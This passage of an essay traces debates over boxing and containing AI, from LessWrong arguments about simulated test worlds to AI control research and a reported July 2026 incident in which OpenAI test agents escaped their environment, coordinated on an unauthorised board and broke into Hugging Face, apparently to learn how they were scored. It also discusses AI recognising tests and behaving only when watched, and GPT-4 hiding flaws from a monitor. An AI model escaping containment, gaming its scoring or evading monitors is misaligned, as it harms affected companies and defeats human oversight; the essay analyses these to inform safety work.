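Another critic of the institute thought its staff habitually dismissed objections by questioning the objector's credibility. If that puts critics off, the staff hear mostly agreement and become more confident than they should be. The critic noted that three downvotes had just hidden another of their own comments. The person who wrote a similar post in 2010 added a note in 2014 saying that its criticisms no longer applied to the institute.

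Neither Goertzel nor Kruel was proposing a box, so their complaints show only how regulars treated doubters in general. Mark complained about the boxing reply itself in the 2015 comments on *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life*. He wrote that "time and time again" people pointed him to the AI-box games as if they demonstrated something, although the set-up was unrealistic and its rules favoured the AI. The member he was answering had also mentioned a Future of Humanity Institute paper with ideas for boxes, but Mark addressed only the games.

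### What the critics got in return

The complaints had some effect. A member posted Goertzel's essay to LessWrong. Three days after Goertzel published the essay, a post appeared about what its writer wanted the institute to publish, and it eventually scored 36 points. In January 2012 Luke Muehlhauser debated Goertzel publicly in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012). He began by listing what they agreed on, including that humanity was on a risky course.

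After Karnofsky's critique, Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky also discussed the institute's strategy with him and two AI researchers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei (later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic). Open Philanthropy's transcript, *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), contains a better argument against relying on simulated tests than Jacob Cannell's critics gave him in 2010. Steinhardt suspected that Yudkowsky didn't trust statistical guarantees. Yudkowsky said he trusted them to do what they actually guarantee. If a thousand independent draws from one barrel all succeed, he would trust the next draw to have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. But he said that a real-world trial after 10,000 simulated ones is a draw from a different barrel, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

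(His figure is about right as a best guess. Laplace's rule, which treats every failure rate as equally likely beforehand, gives 1 in 1,002. A tester who wants 95% confidence can rule out only failure rates above about 3 in 1,000.)

Steinhardt doubted that a system would suggest good policies 10,000 times and then suddenly suggest a terrible one. Yudkowsky answered that the danger came from changes in context, and that a superintelligence would change many conditions that nobody could have varied before it existed. Given this argument, people who want to build a box can study how the tests differ from real use.

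Some readers credited the archive with changing their minds. Alexander told Kruel that he had once held roughly the same views as Kruel and that the Sequences had persuaded him otherwise. When Kruel asked which posts had done it, Alexander was surprised to find none that made the case directly. He thought he might have been influenced by how clever the author was, or might have learned enough about reasoning to notice that he could be wrong. If Alexander couldn't tell whether deference or better reasoning had changed his own mind, an outsider has little hope of telling which one changed minds across a whole forum.

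### Cannell's simulated worlds return

Cannell's idea came back twice after its poor reception in 2010. In 2015 comments on *Steelmaning AI risk critiques*, he said he had made his main argument about four years earlier but had only recently backed it up in detail. He argued that the brain is a general learning machine, that any practical AI would work much the same way, and that people could therefore make AIs safe with the methods they use to raise children.

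He now wanted the simulated worlds mainly for testing designs while the AIs were young and limited. Developers would keep the designs that proved altruistic and reject any that produced sociopaths. They would also control what the AIs knew. He wrote that a million clever, evil humans would be dangerous with modern knowledge but hardly dangerous with only medieval knowledge.

Cannell's main opponent objected to the plan itself. The opponent wrote that a "safe sandbox sim" is much easier to say than to build, and that somebody in a basement would finish a cruder AI first. The opponent also considered the plan morally horrifying. After restating the plan and asking whether the summary was accurate, the opponent apologised and found the plan "less obviously silly" than before, but still thought it was a really bad idea. Cannell replied that anyone whose understanding of AI came mainly from LessWrong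 was "probably biased beyond hope".

Seven years later Cannell published *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022). "LOVE" stands for "Learning Other's Values or Empowerment", where empowerment is roughly an agent's ability to shape its own future. The paper proposed turning alignment, the problem of giving an AI goals people would want it to have, into measurable tests inside simulations. Developers would improve the AI's versions of empathy and altruism from one round of tests to the next.

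Using a simulated world to test an AI's values avoided the 2010 objection that a cure found in a simulation might not work in our world. A test world doesn't have to produce cures, but it does have to show how an AI would treat people. One reader worried that an AI might be hard to contain in a world realistic enough to test its values, and doubted that such worlds would get enough computing power. Another asked about the cost of producing all the AI's training data within the simulation to keep out information about our world.

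These questions were about design, and longer responses were also friendly. *Blog post review* (2022) called the proposal very interesting and complained mainly that Cannell had put his best ideas near the end, where many readers would never reach them. *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* explained at length where its writer agreed and disagreed with Cannell. The writer had read Cannell's posts from 2010 to 2015 when first getting interested in the subject and was "delighted" to see him reappear. The downvotes therefore hadn't stopped at least one interested reader from finding his early work.

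It is hard to say why he did better in 2022. His proposal was more modest, he had become a well-known member, and the success of neural networks had made his bet on brain-like learning look much better. He may have supplied more detail because of the old criticism, but much of what he added came from neuroscience and machine learning. Test worlds had still not become a popular subject on LessWrong. One member, very probably Cannell, had recommended them about seven years earlier, and wrote that the site seldom discussed them because they weren't the kind of deep theory most of its researchers liked.

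The value of such tests depends on the condition Cannell insisted on in 2010, that the AI doesn't know it is being tested. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a design is equally likely to be good or bad, and that a bad one misbehaves in one test world out of ten. If it behaves well in fifty worlds, the chance that it is bad falls from 50% to about 0.5%. But if there is a one in five chance that a bad design would recognise every test and behave, the chance that it is bad after fifty good results is still about 17%, and fifty thousand more would hardly lower that. The keepers in Carl Feynman's 2001 story faced the extreme case, because their prisoner always knew who was visiting.

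### "Why have we given up?"

In December 2021 OpenAI announced WebGPT, a language model that could look things up on the web. Soon afterwards, someone on LessWrong asked why the community had given up on containment. They accepted that nobody could contain a superintelligence forever but thought people could still handicap it. They wrote that the chess program Stockfish would beat them a hundred times in a row even without its queen, but that they could usually win if it gave up its rooks as well.

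A member answered from memory that Yudkowsky had played the AI-box game twice and won both times, after which "the community mostly stopped talking about boxing". The community therefore put no pressure on the laboratories to provide containment. Another member disputed this history, writing that people broadly agreed a box wouldn't hold for long as AI improved, but had never agreed that it was useless in the meantime. To this member, keeping AIs off the internet seemed reasonable.

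Both accounts could be right, because people can think a box is worth having without campaigning for one. The first member forgot Yudkowsky's two losses. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* acknowledges that the gatekeeper sometimes won, but still says the games may have helped convince people in AI safety that constraining a superintelligence was a dead end.

By the spring of 2023, companies were connecting their chatbots to the web, and another commenter retold the history as a joke in which Yudkowsky explains why boxes won't work, the optimists decide not to bother with them, and the safety researchers are shocked. The commenter agreed with Yudkowsky about boxes but asked whether a strong push for boxing would have delayed web-connected chatbots by a year or two, and admitted that nobody can know.

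The most direct testimony came from a member who had proposed a specific box the year before. The AI would learn only from data that contained nothing about humans or computers, and its owners would sell digital goods it made, such as scenery and board games. People worried about AI safety told the member that this might buy a little time but wouldn't work for the most extreme superintelligence. The member suggested using that time for research, but these people thought the plan sounded risky and advised against trying it. By the member's account, they decided a few months later that it was reasonable compared with what everyone else was doing. If the account is accurate, the stock reply discouraged a plan that its critics soon came to see as worthwhile.

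Someone else called the neglect of boxing the community's largest failure so far, arguing that Cannell's simulated worlds were already a "viable boxing method". That overrates a proposal nobody had tried on an advanced AI. Another commenter blamed Yudkowsky for treating any flaw in a safeguard as a reason to throw it away. This is only partly true of the forums, since Yudkowsky had supported safeguards in *Creating Friendly AI*, and regulars such as orthonormal had said only that restraints would "probably" fail.

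Blaming the stock replies for the companies' choices requires some reason to think those companies would have listened to LessWrong. Web access made their products more useful and profitable, so a campaign for boxing might not have caused any delay. It could still have produced tested designs and people who knew how to use them, and the lack of these may have mattered more than the lack of a delay.

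All of this evidence comes from people who had stayed in the community. None of them counts how many containment proposals appeared each year, how many got an argument and how many just a link, or how many of the proposers posted again. None cites a survey asking former members whether such replies had put them off. Researchers could still do the count, because most of the archives are public. They could also have readers judge the quality of each proposal and reply without seeing the vote scores. If equally good proposals got worse replies after voting began in 2009, or if their authors stopped posting sooner, that would be evidence that the replies stifled discussion. Evidence that they sharpened it would be later proposals answering earlier objections more often.

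### What people hear now

In early 2025 a LessWrong member asked why containment wasn't the main strategy for AI safety. The post opened with the standard objections and tried to answer them. To guard against persuasion by the AI, the member suggested screening and training the staff, rotating them in shifts, keeping the AI's output dry, and allowing only people who couldn't release the AI to talk to it. Jimmy Wales had used that last precaution in his 2001 jail. To the objection that a boxed AI would be useless, the member replied that an AI limited to answering questions could still be extremely valuable, and that governments would have to regulate AI companies anyway.

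The member also argued that partial containment gives people more time, whereas partial alignment could be catastrophic. The argument holds only if people know the containment is partial. If they trust it too much, they may run a more dangerous AI than they otherwise would.

One commenter responded with a design for a multi-level box that they had made some years earlier. They thought most of it would no longer work, because companies now run many copies of an AI at once and anyone can download some models. They still hoped that hidden "landmines", secret words or puzzles that would make the AI stop, might work. Someone then read the design and discussed its limits, including how little incentive companies have to cooperate. In 2010, someone had advised the user zero call to read *That Alien Message*.

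The 2025 post cited *AI Control* (2023), in which Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues studied how to safely use an AI that might be trying to deceive its users. They had GPT-4 write programs and try to hide flaws in some of them. They then tested whether the weaker GPT-3.5, which they treated as trustworthy, and a limited number of human checks could catch the flaws. The results are close to the experimental data on boxing that Mark had asked for in 2015, although they concern systems that people can still mostly understand and check. Researchers now call this field "control", and newcomers who propose restraints can work in it.

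RAND, an American think tank, has gone further and suggested that practical safeguards might hold even against a superintelligence. Like Leitl, who in 2002 proposed securing the world's networks, it wants to protect the things an AI might attack. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* says the plan has one large advantage over a box, because it would also protect people from an AI that a careless or hostile owner had let loose. But RAND's list includes air gaps, which physically separate a computer from any network, and human attackers crossed one with the Stuxnet virus. The writer was more hopeful about RAND's proposal to require several people to cooperate before anyone can bypass a control, but was not sure it would work. The writer raised these objections in detail and concluded that the work should continue.

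### The break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability in a supposedly isolated environment broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

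This supports the reason Yudkowsky and Billy Brown gave in 1998 about faulty software more clearly than their other reasons. The agents only had to be good enough at hacking, which was the ability OpenAI was testing, and didn't have to be superintelligent. A developer who tests an AI's ability to break into computers needs an unusually strong box. Brian Atkins's sealed building, with no cable leading out of the room, would have been a better place for OpenAI's test than a network that depended on software to keep the agents in.

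The incident supports a weaker form of the regulars' argument about goals, but not the argument about persuasion, because a break-in doesn't show whether a gatekeeper would give in. On METR's account, the agents were only trying to understand how their work was being scored, and that was enough to lead them to break into another company's computers. But OpenAI had also trained these agents to behave well, and that training failed along with the box, so the incident doesn't show that goals are safer to rely on than restraints.

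The incident also shows how an off-switch can fail without any resistance from the AI. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. OpenAI didn't work out until the 20th that its agents had probably been responsible, and then it moved to contain them. For a week after the attack ended, a working off-switch would have been useless because OpenAI didn't know it had a reason to use it.

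In September OpenAI listed containment, alignment training and monitoring as parts of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to run. Wales and Cannell had also wanted a box as one safeguard among several. If each of the three has a 10% chance of failing and they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.1%. But the July incident suggests a risk that something could defeat all three at once, such as an AI that hacks its monitors as easily as its box. If there is also a 2% chance of that, the chance that all three fail rises to about 2.1%.

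The evidence on competition is mixed. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until the 28th. After another agent got past its restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI paused training and most other work with its most capable models, and said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. So a leading company will sometimes stop, at least after something has gone wrong. Yudkowsky argued in 1998 that less scrupulous groups would then take the lead, but a pause announced in late September is too recent to show whether they will.
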